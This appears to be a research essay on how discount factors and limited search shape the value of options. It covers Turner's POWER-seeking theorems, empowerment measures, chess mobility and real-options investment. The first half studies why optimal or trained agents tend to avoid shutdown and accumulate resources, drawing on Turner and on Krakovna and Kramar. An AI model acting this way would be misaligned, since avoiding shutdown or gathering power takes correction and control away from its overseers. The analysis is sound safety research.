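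To see why γ doesn't matter, suppose the larger part is on the right and some reward function makes going left better. If we swap the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right, the right becomes worth at least what the left was worth before, since the agent can follow the same path through the copy. The left becomes worth what the copy was worth before, which was less, so the swapped reward function favours going right. Every reward function that favours the left has its own swapped partner that favours the right, so those that favour the left can't be in the majority. The argument holds for any γ because a copied path gives the same rewards at the same steps.

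In the fork, an agent that goes left is in its final state from the first step onwards. Every path on the right takes k steps to reach a final state, so the right contains no copy of the left path, however many final states it has. If we swap the left-hand reward x with the reward of a final state on the right, the agent has to go right to get x, and x arrives k steps later, when it is worth γ^k·x. With γ = 0.5 and a delay of five steps, that is 1/32 of what going left was worth before the swap, which may well be less than going left is worth now.

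If the left-hand path also took k extra steps, the right-hand branch would again contain a copy of the left-hand one. Going right would then be optimal for n/(n + 1) of goals at every γ above 0, even with a long delay and γ = 0.01. Steep discounting counts against the flexible branch only when the two branches differ in delay.

One might hope that the theorem's conclusion survives without a copy as long as the states on the way can pay rewards too. It doesn't always. Take a fork with two states on the way and two final states on the right, and a goal that consists mainly in avoiding one bad state. The bad state pays 0, and the other four pay 1, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. There are 120 ways to distribute these rewards over the five states. At γ = 0.9:

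- If the bad state is on the left (24 ways), the agent should go right.
- If it is on the way (48 ways), the agent should go left, because it can't get to the right without passing through it.
- If it is one of the final states on the right (48 ways), the agent can ignore it. The small differences among the other rewards decide, and they favour each side 24 times.

Going left is optimal in 72 of 120 cases, although the right has more options. When a goal includes a bad state to avoid, the journey is risky because that state might be at more places along it.

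Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that their theorem needs "hard-to-satisfy", and the fork shows that a small change can break them. What counts as an option also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad points out that if the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem favours entering that network.

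Another result in the 2021 version does not require equal timing, but it applies to an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, the limiting case of γ = 1. Only final states and repeating cycles affect this average, since any finite delay disappears from it. Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies for average reward tend to lead to the larger set of such endings, and so tend to avoid a single fixed ending such as shutdown. In the fork, this agent goes right for n/(n + 1) of goals, even if the journey takes a million steps.

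They conjecture from this that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of other agents, when γ is close to 1. How close it would have to be depends on the delay. If going right leads to ten final states after 1,000 unrewarded steps, it is optimal for most goals only if γ is above 0.9994, an effective horizon of nearly 1,700 steps. At γ = 0.99, which is usually considered patient, going right is optimal for fewer than one goal in 20,000.

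A low discount factor doesn't rule out any particular behaviour, though. Turner and colleagues also prove that for any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1, there is another reward function that makes exactly the same policies optimal at a different γ. Suppose an agent can go left to a final state with a reward of 0.8 per step, or right through an intermediate state with no reward to a final state with a reward of 1 per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes right, and an agent with γ = 0.5 goes left. But if the rewards are 4 on the left, 4 in the intermediate state and 5 in the final state on the right, the agent with γ = 0.5 also goes right, because it gets as much reward on the way as it would on the left, and more afterwards. An observer who sees an agent take a long route therefore can't tell whether the agent is patient or is rewarded along the way.

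### Detours to powerful states

Even a patient agent can have good reason to pass up a state with high POWER. In a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner corrected an earlier claim of his after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with it. For example, a student might choose between college, which leads to either of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third but lets her go to college afterwards. Trade school keeps all three careers open, so it gives her more POWER if she is patient. But if each career is equally likely to be the one she likes best, two times out of three she should go straight to college, since trade school would be a detour.

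Patience doesn't change this figure, but it does affect which school gives her more POWER. If only careers give reward, and she can enter each one a step after the right school, trade school has the higher POWER only if γ is above about 0.82. Below that, having two careers available now is better on average than having one available now and two later.

Turner concluded that it isn't generally true that agents seek out the states with the most power, because where they should go depends on where they start. He made some other claims only for farsighted agents, such as that most would stay alive in Pac-Man and put off the end of a game of tic-tac-toe. The 2021 paper also proves that moves towards higher POWER aren't always the ones most goals favour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks an agent's options.

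A reader of Turner's post suggested that a less farsighted agent would do better by seeking power. Turner replied that his theorems are about discounting and assume that the agent can work out the best policy, but he agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent with a short search depth. Such an agent can't see which distant options it will want, so it has a reason to keep several. A short search depth can therefore make flexibility more attractive, even though steep discounting makes delayed flexibility less so.

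### From optimal policies to trained agents

These theorems and the fork example are about optimal policies, which training rarely produces, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might go left at γ = 0.99 because it rarely went right during training and never learned what was there. Another might go right at γ = 0.5 because it learned to do so in an environment where the journey was shorter.

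Turner later came to think that reasoning from optimal policies was misguided, and that he had been wrong to defend it. For example, a human who was optimal for reproduction would probably be born with an enormous amount of knowledge, but we can infer very little from this about what actual people do. He still thought the theorems were useful for understanding agents that plan with goals of their own. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why agents might treat human intervention as a cost, also cites Turner's argument that reward isn't what trained policies optimise, and accepts it as a caution about the theorems it relies on.

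The theorems are still useful even for agents that aren't optimal. A good chess player is far from optimal but will still avoid an obvious checkmate, and a competent agent can likewise notice that one path leads to far more reward than another. If the agent in the fork has γ = 0.5 and the right-hand states are ten steps away, a moderate reward on the left is worth hundreds of times more than anything on the right, and even a mediocre planner should see that. Where the two sides are worth about the same, small errors in training could tip the choice either way. This argument holds only if the agent plans towards a goal, and if its goal and discount factor are the ones in the model.

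Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They show that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power in a range of quite different procedures, including some that are far from optimal.

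But steep discounting can make an agent hard to retarget towards distant options. In the fork with γ = 0.5 and five steps on the way, moving the agent's favourite reward from the left to the right redirects it only if that reward is more than 32 times the best reward remaining on the left, assuming no other state on the right is better. If the agent gets reward from only one final state, moving that reward to the right always redirects it. So even with the weaker condition, we still need to know what kind of goal the agent has.

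The goal that an agent learns may also differ from the reward used to train it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

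The rewards an agent receives in training may also fail to determine how patient it is. If the best move in every training task also gave the largest immediate reward, an agent that cares only about the next step would behave the same in training as one that cares about the next thousand. They would first behave differently when faced with a choice where the better reward takes longer to reach.

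## Do short-sighted agents want no options, or only nearby ones?

An agent that cares only about its next step still does better with ten possible next steps than with one. As γ falls to 0, a state's POWER becomes the reward of the best state reachable in one step, averaged over many reward functions. With uniform rewards, that average is 1/2 with one possible next state and 10/11 with ten. Steep discounting makes distant options worthless but leaves the nearest ones valuable, so the discount factor affects which position gives an agent the most POWER.

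### The next step and the whole future

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a result for each extreme of the discount factor γ. Proposition F.218 covers γ = 0. It assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, that rewards vary, and that each action has only one possible outcome in the agent's current state and in the states one step away. Then the action that most increases the agent's POWER leads to the state with the most immediate successors.

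Proposition F.219 covers γ = 1, where later rewards count as much as immediate ones. If the agent can stay in its current state, no other action gives it more POWER on average, because it can still take that action later and then do whatever it could have done by taking it now. This holds for any distribution of bounded rewards, even if actions have random outcomes.

To see how the two results differ, imagine an agent in the hall of a house. The hall leads up to a landing and down to a passage. The landing leads to two bedrooms, and the passage leads to four storerooms, which all lead only to the same cellar. The agent can stay in the hall, either bedroom or the cellar for as long as it likes, but it has to move on from everywhere else and can't turn back. With uniform rewards for each place, its POWER is as follows.

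| Where the agent is | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Landing | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Passage | 4/5 | 1/2 |

At γ = 0, the passage gives the agent the most POWER because it has four successors. At γ = 1, only the places where the agent can stay matter, and the passage leads to just one of them, while an agent in the hall can still choose among all four. The landing overtakes the passage at γ = 4/9.

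The passage's high POWER at γ = 0 doesn't give the agent a reason to go there. An agent in the hall with γ = 0 chooses whichever of the hall, the landing and the passage has the highest reward. It ignores the storerooms because they are two steps away. Once it is in the passage, it benefits from having four storerooms to choose from, but it would not have given up any reward to get there.

POWER obscures this because its definition rescales the agent's future reward. Suppose an agent will learn its goal only when it arrives in its next state. Without the rescaling, the most reward it should give up to arrive in the better state is γ/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER. For reaching the passage instead of the landing, that limit is 0.0013 at γ = 0.01 and at most 0.02 at any discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the landing is worth 16 more than the passage, which is far more than the agent could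 lose in a single step. So nearby options do matter to a very impatient agent, but it should give up very little reward for them.

Turner suggests that greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER. They have no such tendency at γ = 0, and other considerations can outweigh it at slightly higher values. In another of his small environments, going right gives the agent more POWER than going up whenever γ is above 0. But at γ = 0.12, with rewards that are more often high than low, going up is optimal for about 91% of reward functions.

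### Maps of a maze

In 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER in gridworlds, which are simulated mazes made of square cells. He drew each cell's reward from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and found the best policy by value iteration. This method starts with a guess at each cell's value, then repeatedly replaces it with the cell's reward plus γ times the value of the best cell the agent can move to, until the values settle. A cell's POWER is its average value over many such draws, rescaled as in Turner's definition.

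At γ = 0.01, POWER was roughly the same at all the junctions in the maze. It was lower in corridor cells and lowest at dead ends, again with little variation within each group. This is what one would expect from Turner's result for γ = 0. Counting the choice to stay put, an agent has four possible next cells at a junction of three corridors, three in a corridor and two at a dead end. The corresponding POWER values are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.67.

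At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. Harris compares an outer junction, at least ten steps from the far corner, with a central one within seven steps of every cell. Both have the same number of exits, so a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at either, but a far-sighted agent has more at the central one. Harris found the same shift between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

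The colours on each map are scaled to its own highest and lowest values, so they don't show how big the differences are. If an agent can stay in any cell and undo any step, every cell must have the same POWER at γ = 1, because Proposition F.219 implies that no step in either direction can increase it. The centre stands out at γ = 0.99 because delay still matters a little. At that discount rate, a target seven steps away is worth 3% more than the same target ten steps away, compared with only 0.03% more at γ = 0.9999.

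The maps show what positions are worth on average over many goals, so an agent with a particular goal may not head for the positions they rate highest. With γ = 0.01, it moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward, even if that cell is a dead end. With γ = 0.99, it heads for a high-reward cell and passes through the centre only if it is on the way. Harris proposed, but did not run, an experiment that would track agents along their paths to see whether their POWER rises as they reach junctions and then falls as they approach their goals. Turner likewise compares POWER to money, which a consumer earns in order to spend.

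### Counting the states within reach

An older measure of an agent's options uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) define *n-step empowerment* as the most information an agent could send to its own sensors through its next n actions. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that if nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps and tell apart. For example, an agent on a large open grid that can stay or move in four directions can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its 5-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits.

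With n = 1, empowerment depends on the number of immediate successors, so under the conditions of Proposition F.218 it ranks positions in the same order as POWER at γ = 0. With a larger n, it reflects more of the surroundings. Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment grows slowly with n in a uniform world and jumps when something new comes within reach, such as an object the agent can manipulate.

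A researcher has to choose n by hand. Turner criticises this choice as arbitrary and objects that it ignores the agent's discount factor. Empowerment can also depend on whether n is odd or even. Suppose an agent has to alternate between a hall and one of two rooms. If it starts in the hall, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, but only in the hall after an even number. Its empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1 bit and 0 bits, however large n becomes.

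Turner's other objection is that empowerment counts only where an agent can end up. Suppose one restaurant lets a guest choose one of two starters and then one of two main courses, while another offers two fixed menus, each with its own starter and main course. In both restaurants she can reach either of two starters and later either of two main courses, so her empowerment is the same. But if she rates each dish between 0 and 1, with every rating equally likely, free choice gives her an average total of 1.33 and the fixed menus give her 1.23. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring an agent's influence over the whole path, but it still uses a window of fixed length.

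POWER also depends on a number, the discount factor γ. If an agent discounts at a known rate, a researcher can use that rate and doesn't have to invent one. But Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would also apply to a bacterium or a chimpanzee, which have no stated discount factor.

Computation also limits the choice of n. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. A researcher may therefore choose a short horizon to limit computation, even if the agent's interests extend much further.

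### Caring little and seeing little

Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, even with no bottle to open at the moment. Most people would say yes because they generally prefer to be prepared, not because they have compared all the ways their lives might go with and without one. Someone like this may care about events decades away even though she can work out very little about them.

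An agent with a low discount factor is short-sighted because it gives distant results almost no weight, even if it can predict exactly what an option will bring in ten steps. An agent with long-term goals and a short search depth gives those results full weight but can't work out what they will be. Turner accepted gaining power as a rule of thumb for this second kind of agent.

Chess programs are scored only on the result of the game, but they usually can't search that far ahead. *Research Re* (2024) considers a program that evaluates a million positions per second and has to play 40 moves in two hours. With about 35 legal moves in each position, it could search only five or six moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. To deal with this limit, Shannon (1950) proposed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a program should estimate how good a position is instead of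 searching to the end of the game.

Such estimates often include *mobility*, the number of moves available to a player. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists it as a typical part of a chess evaluation, along with material, king safety and control of the centre. A program that can't search to the end of the game can use mobility as a sign that its position is good, even though having many legal moves doesn't itself win the game.

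Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, compared mobility with results in 380 master games in which neither player had won material by move 20. The greater White's advantage in mobility at that point, the better White's results were. On Slater's scale from −1 to 1, an advantage of 0.11 went with about the same surplus of wins as being a pawn up. But mobility predicted individual games poorly. Predictions based on it scored 63 error points per hundred games, compared with 89 for random guesses.

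Slater suggested that a computer might play chess tolerably if it maximised its advantage in mobility as well as handling immediate tactics. Alan Turing, in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, objected that a useful measure of who is ahead isn't necessarily a good goal. He compared aiming for such a measure to basing advice on statistics about the laundry of men in various positions. Mobility may be a by-product of good play, in which case pursuing it won't necessarily make a program play well.

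A later experiment gives a reason mobility might matter anyway. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program score positions with random numbers. It played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play improved rapidly as it searched deeper. Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, explain this by showing that such a program tends to choose moves that leave it more choice later and its opponent less.

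The reason is the same arithmetic that gives a state with many successors a high POWER. Suppose one move leaves the opponent two replies and another leaves five. The program gives each resulting position a random score and assumes that the opponent will choose the lowest. The lowest of the seven scores has a 5/7 chance of being among the five replies, so 71% of the time the program chooses the move that leaves two, even though it wasn't programmed to value mobility.

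Levene and Fenner acknowledge that this helps only in games where mobility is an advantage. They also show that searching deeper doesn't always help, since a move that leaves more choice within a short search may not do so within a longer one.

### What happens when an agent can't search far

An agent that can't see where its choices lead is uncertain about its own future, like the traveller who doesn't know whether her meeting will take place. Limiting its search can therefore make options more valuable to it.

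Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can go left to one final state or right to ten, with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 that it can't see yet. If it goes right, it can compare all ten states before choosing one. It should expect 1/2 per step from the left-hand state and 10/11 from the best one on the right, so it should go right even if that takes up to 59 more steps. If it could see that the left-hand state gives 0.9 and the best one on the right gives 0.85, it would go left. With γ = 0.5, an agent that can't see the rewards shouldn't go right if that takes even one more step.

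If an agent searches only a limited number of steps ahead and adds up only the rewards it finds, it treats everything beyond as worthless and behaves like an agent with a short horizon. A chess program that searched six moves ahead this way would rate most positions the same, because it would rarely find a checkmate. Designers therefore add an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. If that function estimates what might happen later, it can lead the program to keep options open.

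A limited search does make an option worthless if the agent can't find it. In Turner's example of a lottery, some way of choosing a ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a player therefore has the power to win. He defines a version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows instead of the best one that exists. For example, a green room might have half its doors leading to one final state and half to another, while a blue room has one door leading to a third, one to a fourth, and an astronomical number to a fifth. A perfectly patient agent that knows every door has a POWER of 2/3 in the green room and 3/4 in the blue room. If it tries doors at random, it will in practice find only one final state from the blue room, so its POWER there is 1/2 and the green room is better.

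More computing power could help this agent find the two rare doors, which would give it a reason to prefer the blue room. But with γ = 0.5, it should still give up little for a payoff ten steps away.

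## Does impatience make an investor wait less or more?

For the forest owner, impatience counted against waiting, because waiting meant giving up income now to gain later. But someone deciding when to build a factory keeps her money while she waits, so the more impatient she is, the more she prefers to pay later.

### A factory that can wait a year

Dixit and Pindyck illustrate this choice with a widget factory in their 1994 book. Siddiqui's lecture notes, *TIØ 1*, follow the book and give the figures. The factory costs 1,600, starts work at once, and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with even odds, and then stay there. The firm can't recover its money once it has built the factory.

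At a discount rate of 10%, an income of 200 a year starting next year is worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. Building now is therefore worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600

If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has an even chance of paying 1,600 next year and receiving 300 a year from then on. That plan is worth

½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) = 773

The option value is the difference, 173. The same calculation at other rates gives these results:

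| Discount rate | Build now | Wait a year, then decide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | Build now |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | Wait |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | Wait |
| 25% | −600 | 0 | Never build |

A firm with a discount rate below about 7.6% does better to build now, while a less patient firm does better to wait. Above about 23%, the factory isn't worth building even at a price of 300.

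To see why, compare what the firm loses and saves by waiting instead of building now:

| | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's income | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Paying a year later | +76 | +145 | +267 |
| Not building if the price falls | 0 | +227 | +417 |
| Total | −124 | +173 | +483 |

Waiting costs the firm the first year's income, which is 200 whatever the discount rate. A higher rate increases the benefit of paying for the factory later. It also increases the benefit of not building if the price falls, because a factory that earns 100 a year takes a long time to recover its cost, and an impatient firm gives little weight to income from later years. At 5%, even that factory is worth building. The firm would build whatever it learned, so the information is worth nothing and waiting only delays the income.

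A limited horizon has a similar effect. Suppose the firm doesn't discount but counts only the income it receives before a fixed date. It should build at once if doing so would give it 14 or more years of income before that date, wait if it would give 7 to 12, and never build if it would give 6 or fewer. At 13 years, the firm is indifferent between building at once and waiting.

Siddiqui also calculates the lowest price this year at which the firm would build at once, using a rate of 10%. This threshold is 249 if the price may rise or fall by half, and 388 if it may rise or fall by three-quarters. A firm that had to build now or never would need only 145 in either case. Siddiqui credits Bernanke (1983) with observing that only the size of the possible fall affects the threshold for building at once. A bigger rise benefits both plans equally, because the firm will have a factory next year whether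 it waited or not, but only a firm that waited can avoid the loss if the price falls.

### Paying for the right to decide later

Suppose the firm can build next year only if it buys a permit today for 100. At a 10% discount rate, buying the permit and waiting is worth 773 − 100 = 673, which is more than the 600 from building now, so the firm should buy it. At 20%, the right to decide next year is worth only 83, which is less than the permit's price, so the firm should drop the project.

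At a discount rate of 5%, the firm shouldn't buy the permit either, but this time because it would rather build now. It should pay 100 for the permit only if its discount rate is between about 8.8% and 19.5%. The most it should pay is 173 at 10%, 350 at 14.3% (where building now just breaks even), 83 at 20% and nothing above about 23%.

If the site isn't ready and the firm can't build this year, greater impatience only makes the permit less attractive, because the firm, like the traveller with her refundable ticket, pays today for something that can benefit it only later. The most the firm should pay falls from 2,476 at a 5% discount rate to 773 at 10%, 83 at 20% and nothing at 25%.

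### How much more than its cost should a project be worth?

In the factory example, the price changes only once. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, solved the problem for a project whose value keeps changing. An investor can pay a fixed cost I whenever she likes, and immediately receives something worth V. This value grows by α per year on average and fluctuates randomly with a volatility of σ, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. (Formally, it follows a geometric Brownian motion.) The opportunity never expires. With a discount rate of r, the investor should invest as soon as V/I reaches

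β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

If r is greater than α, β is above 1 and the investor should wait until the project is worth more than it costs. If α were as high as r, the project's value would grow as fast as she discounts it, so she would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

Suppose the project has a volatility of 20% and no average growth. At a discount rate of 4%, β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so she should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The threshold falls to 1.56 times its cost at 10% and 1.22 times at 50%, so here impatience shortens the wait. If the project starts out worth exactly its cost, the chance that it ever reaches the threshold is 50% at a rate of 4%, 64% at 10% and 82% at 50%.

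The result differs from the factory's because this investor receives the whole value of the project when she pays for it. A higher discount rate therefore reduces the value of what she might get by waiting, but not of what she gets by investing today.

McDonald and Siegel show that a risk of losing the project has the same effect. Suppose the investor's discount rate is 4% and each year there is about a 6% chance that a rival's invention will make the project worthless before she invests. She should use the threshold for a 10% discount rate and invest when the project is worth 1.56 times its cost.

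### The same rule for a project that pays an income

Dobbs, in *How Bad Can Short Termism Be?*, applies this rule to a project that brings in a fluctuating income after the investor has paid for it. If the income has no tendency to grow, the project is worth its current yearly income divided by r. The investor still waits until V/I reaches β/(β − 1), which means that the yearly income has to reach

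r · I · β/(β − 1)

The table gives both thresholds for a project that costs 100, again with a volatility of 20% and no growth.

| Discount rate | Lump sum at which to invest | Yearly income at which to invest |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 | 8 |
| 10% | 156 | 16 |
| 50% | 122 | 61 |

As the discount rate rises, the required lump sum falls but the required income rises. Suppose the project currently brings in 10 a year. At a rate of 4% it is worth 250, more than the required 200, so the investor should go ahead. At 10% it is worth only 100, less than the required 156, so she should wait. Impatience lowers the required ratio of value to cost, but it lowers the value of the income much more.

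The factory follows the same pattern. At 10%, a firm that had to build now or never would need a price of 145, and the option to wait multiplies this by 1.71, raising the threshold to 249. At 20%, the multiplier falls to 1.56, but the threshold rises to 415 because the now-or-never price is 267.

Impatience favours the plan that brings gains sooner or costs later. If the investment pays a lump sum, impatience favours investing now, because waiting delays the whole net gain. If it pays an income, impatience favours waiting, because investing now means paying at once for money that will arrive over many years. Impatience counts against keeping an option open only when doing so pays later, as it does for the forest and the permit.

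### When interest rates change

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses the same formula but concludes that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, even for a lump sum. He holds fixed the project's payout rate, which is the yearly income from a completed project as a share of its value. An investor who waits forgoes this income. The total return is the payout rate plus the growth rate, so if the return rises with the interest rate and the payout rate stays the same, the project's value must grow faster.

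With a payout rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the threshold is 2.00 times the cost at an interest rate of 4%, 3.22 times at 10% and about 13 times at 50%. At 50%, the project's value grows by 46% a year on average, so the investor has good reason to wait. Pindyck's explanation is that postponing the investment reduces the present value of the cost at the interest rate, but reduces the present value of the project only at the payout rate.

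McDonald and Siegel knew that the standard theory of stock options gives this result, but chose to hold the growth rate fixed instead. That is the right choice for comparing investors with different degrees of patience, because a project doesn't grow faster when its owner becomes less patient. Pindyck's choice may be better for studying what happens when market interest rates rise and asset prices adjust.

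The same investor may also wait if she is very patient or very impatient, and invest at once if she is in between. Suppose she can open a quarry for 1,600. It will earn 1,000 this year, and next year she will learn whether it goes on earning 1,000 a year forever or floods, in which case she will have to pay 10 a year forever to pump out the water. The odds are even, and she will learn the answer whether or not she has opened the quarry. (The figures are made up.)

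- At a discount rate of 1%, she should wait, because the endless pumping bill is worth about 1,000 to her today.
- At 10%, the bill is worth only 100, and she should open the quarry at once to get the first year's income.
- At 40%, she should wait again, because paying the 1,600 a year later saves her a lot.

Chetty (2007), in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*, finds that the cost of capital and the cost of delay can produce a similar pattern for total investment in an economy. When interest rates are low, raising them increases investment because delay becomes more expensive. Beyond some point, further increases reduce investment. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) found that the age at which firms first sold shares to the public doesn't simply rise or fall with the interest rate. They explain that both very high and very low rates can encourage delay. The pattern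 fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and many other things influence when a firm goes public.

### Investors who will change their minds

All these investors discount exponentially. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2006) replaces exponential discounting in the McDonald–Siegel model with a form of hyperbolic discounting. The investor's "present" lasts a random length of time. She discounts everything at a constant rate, and multiplies the value of anything that comes after the present by a further factor of less than 1. When the present ends, a new one begins, and she then applies the extra discount only to what comes after the new one.

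Grenadier and Wang distinguish naive investors, who believe they will stick to their current plans, from sophisticated investors, who know they will be just as impatient later as they are now. If the project pays a lump sum, both types invest earlier than a consistent investor, and sophisticated investors invest earliest.

Suppose the discount rate is 4%, volatility is 20%, there is no growth, and the present lasts a year on average, with everything after it counting for 30% less. In Grenadier and Wang's model, a consistent investor then waits until the project is worth 2.00 times its cost, while the naive investor invests at 1.47 times and the sophisticated one at 1.37. Both invest earlier because they want the payoff before the extra discount applies. The naive investor finds waiting more attractive than the sophisticated one does because she believes that, if she doesn't invest soon, she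 will hold out for 2.00. The sophisticated investor knows she will settle for less, so she expects to gain less by waiting. Grenadier and Wang remark that if the consistent choice is the best one, the naive investor's false belief brings her closer to it.

If the project pays an income, both types wait longer than a consistent investor. With the figures above and a steady income, a consistent investor values the project at 25 times its yearly income, and a hyperbolic one at about 18 times. The hyperbolic investor pays the cost now, while most of the income comes later and gets the extra discount. A sophisticated investor still has a reason to invest before her later self can make a worse decision, but the lower value she places on the income outweighs it.

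Grenadier and Wang apply this to property. If developers discount hyperbolically, those who sell a building as soon as they finish it should build too early, and those who keep it and collect the rent should build too late. Grenadier and Wang mention a press article that blamed developers who sell for an oversupply of offices, but they don't test the prediction. They assume that the investor can't sell the opportunity to someone with more consistent preferences, and they think individuals and small partnerships are more likely to behave this way than firms with professional managers.

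### When the opportunity expires

Even a perfectly patient investor may hurry if the opportunity won't last. Pindyck's examples are a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire, and a competitor that is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

The longer the firm can wait to build the factory, the higher the price must be to justify building now, because committing now gives up more chance to learn. At a discount rate of 10%, a firm that must build now or never should build if the price is above 145. If it can wait one year, it should build now only if the price is above 249. In another version Siddiqui considers, the firm can wait two years and the price can again rise or fall by half in the second year, which raises the threshold to about 300.

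So a short horizon can delay investment or speed it up, depending on whether it limits the income the firm counts or the time it has to build. A firm that counts only seven years of income waits instead of building at once. If the opportunity to build ends tonight, the firm builds today at a price of 200, although it would have waited if it could.

The horizon in *Decision Horizon and Idiosyncratic Risk* (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2017) is a deadline of this kind. Choi and colleagues modelled an owner who has several projects and can carry out only one at a time before they all expire. Their examples include drilling licences in Alberta, which initially last two, four or five years depending on the region, and venture capital funds, most of which have a ten-year life. Researchers on a tenure clock may face a similar constraint when they choose which papers to work on.

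The owner in the model is risk-averse and can't insure against her projects' risks. If she has plenty of time, she carries out the steadier projects first and holds on to the volatile ones. The volatile projects gain the most from waiting because she can drop them if they go badly and profit if they go well. With less time, this advantage shrinks until her dislike of risk outweighs it, and she carries out the volatile projects first. She ends up with a lower value that also fluctuates more.

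Choi and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on public firms from 1997 to 2015. Firms with short horizons had more volatility that didn't come from the market as a whole. As the model predicts, the link was stronger where insiders owned more of the shares and in firms that depended more on real options. But the researchers had no direct measure of how long firms had to decide, so they used one that partly reflects competition between products. Competition might well make a firm's returns more volatile even if its managers never rush a project, and earlier studies had already linked competition to volatility.

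### Why a demand for quick payback can protect an option

Many firms turn down projects that take more than a few years to pay for themselves. Dobbs cites surveys in which senior managers set limits of two to four years. The surveys also show that firms often set their hurdle rate, the minimum return they require, at least five percentage points above their cost of capital. Boyle and Guthrie (2005), in *Payback Without Apology*, report that between 40% and 90% of US firms use the payback period to choose projects, depending on the survey, mostly alongside methods that discount future income. Finance textbooks usually criticise the payback method because it ignores everything a project earns after recovering its cost.

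Yet a payback limit can lead managers to the right decision even if they have never heard of option value. Suppose the widget firm's true discount rate is 10%. If its managers accept any project whose discounted income exceeds its cost, they build at once and gain 600. If they also require payback within six years, they turn the factory down, because at a price of 200 it takes eight years to recover the 1,600 cost. Next year, they build if the price has risen to 300, because payback then takes just over five years, and refuse if it has fallen to 100, so they follow the plan worth 773.

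A hurdle rate of 20% has the same result. At that rate, the factory looks like a loss this year but will look worthwhile next year if the price rises. By acting as if they were more impatient than they are, the managers keep the option to wait, even though they haven't calculated its value.

The limit has to be roughly right, though. If the managers set the limit at four years, they never build and gain nothing. If the firm's true discount rate is 5%, it should build at once, which is worth 2,600, but the six-year limit leaves it with 2,238.

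Dobbs asked how much a firm loses by applying one fixed limit to many kinds of project. He compared firms that do this with firms that follow the best rule, and with firms that invest as soon as a project's discounted income covers its cost. If a project costs 100 and is currently worth 100, with a discount rate of 10% and no growth, a firm that invests as soon as it breaks even gains nothing. The table shows what the opportunity to invest in this project is worth under other rules in the model Dobbs uses.

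| Rule | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Invest when the project breaks even | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible rule | 16.2 | 30.9 |
| Payback within four years | 11.6 | 30.9 |
| Payback within two years | 4.5 | 24.9 |

At 40% volatility, the four-year payback limit costs the firm almost nothing, because the best limit is a little over four years. At 20% volatility, the best limit is just over six years, so the four-year limit makes the firm wait too long. Dobbs likewise finds that short-term limits lose fairly little when a project has good growth prospects or at least moderate volatility.

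Boyle and Guthrie argue that uncertainty about interest rates is another reason to be stricter with projects that pay back slowly. Suppose two projects each cost 100 and have a net value of 10 at the current rate of 10%. One pays 121 a year after the firm invests, and the other pays 740 after twenty years. Next year, the rate will be either 8% or 12%, with even odds. The firm should start the short project now, because its net value will hardly change and waiting only delays it. The long project will have a net value of about 59 if the rate falls, and the firm can drop it if the rate rises. Waiting is worth about 27 for the long project, compared with 10 for investing now, so the firm should wait.

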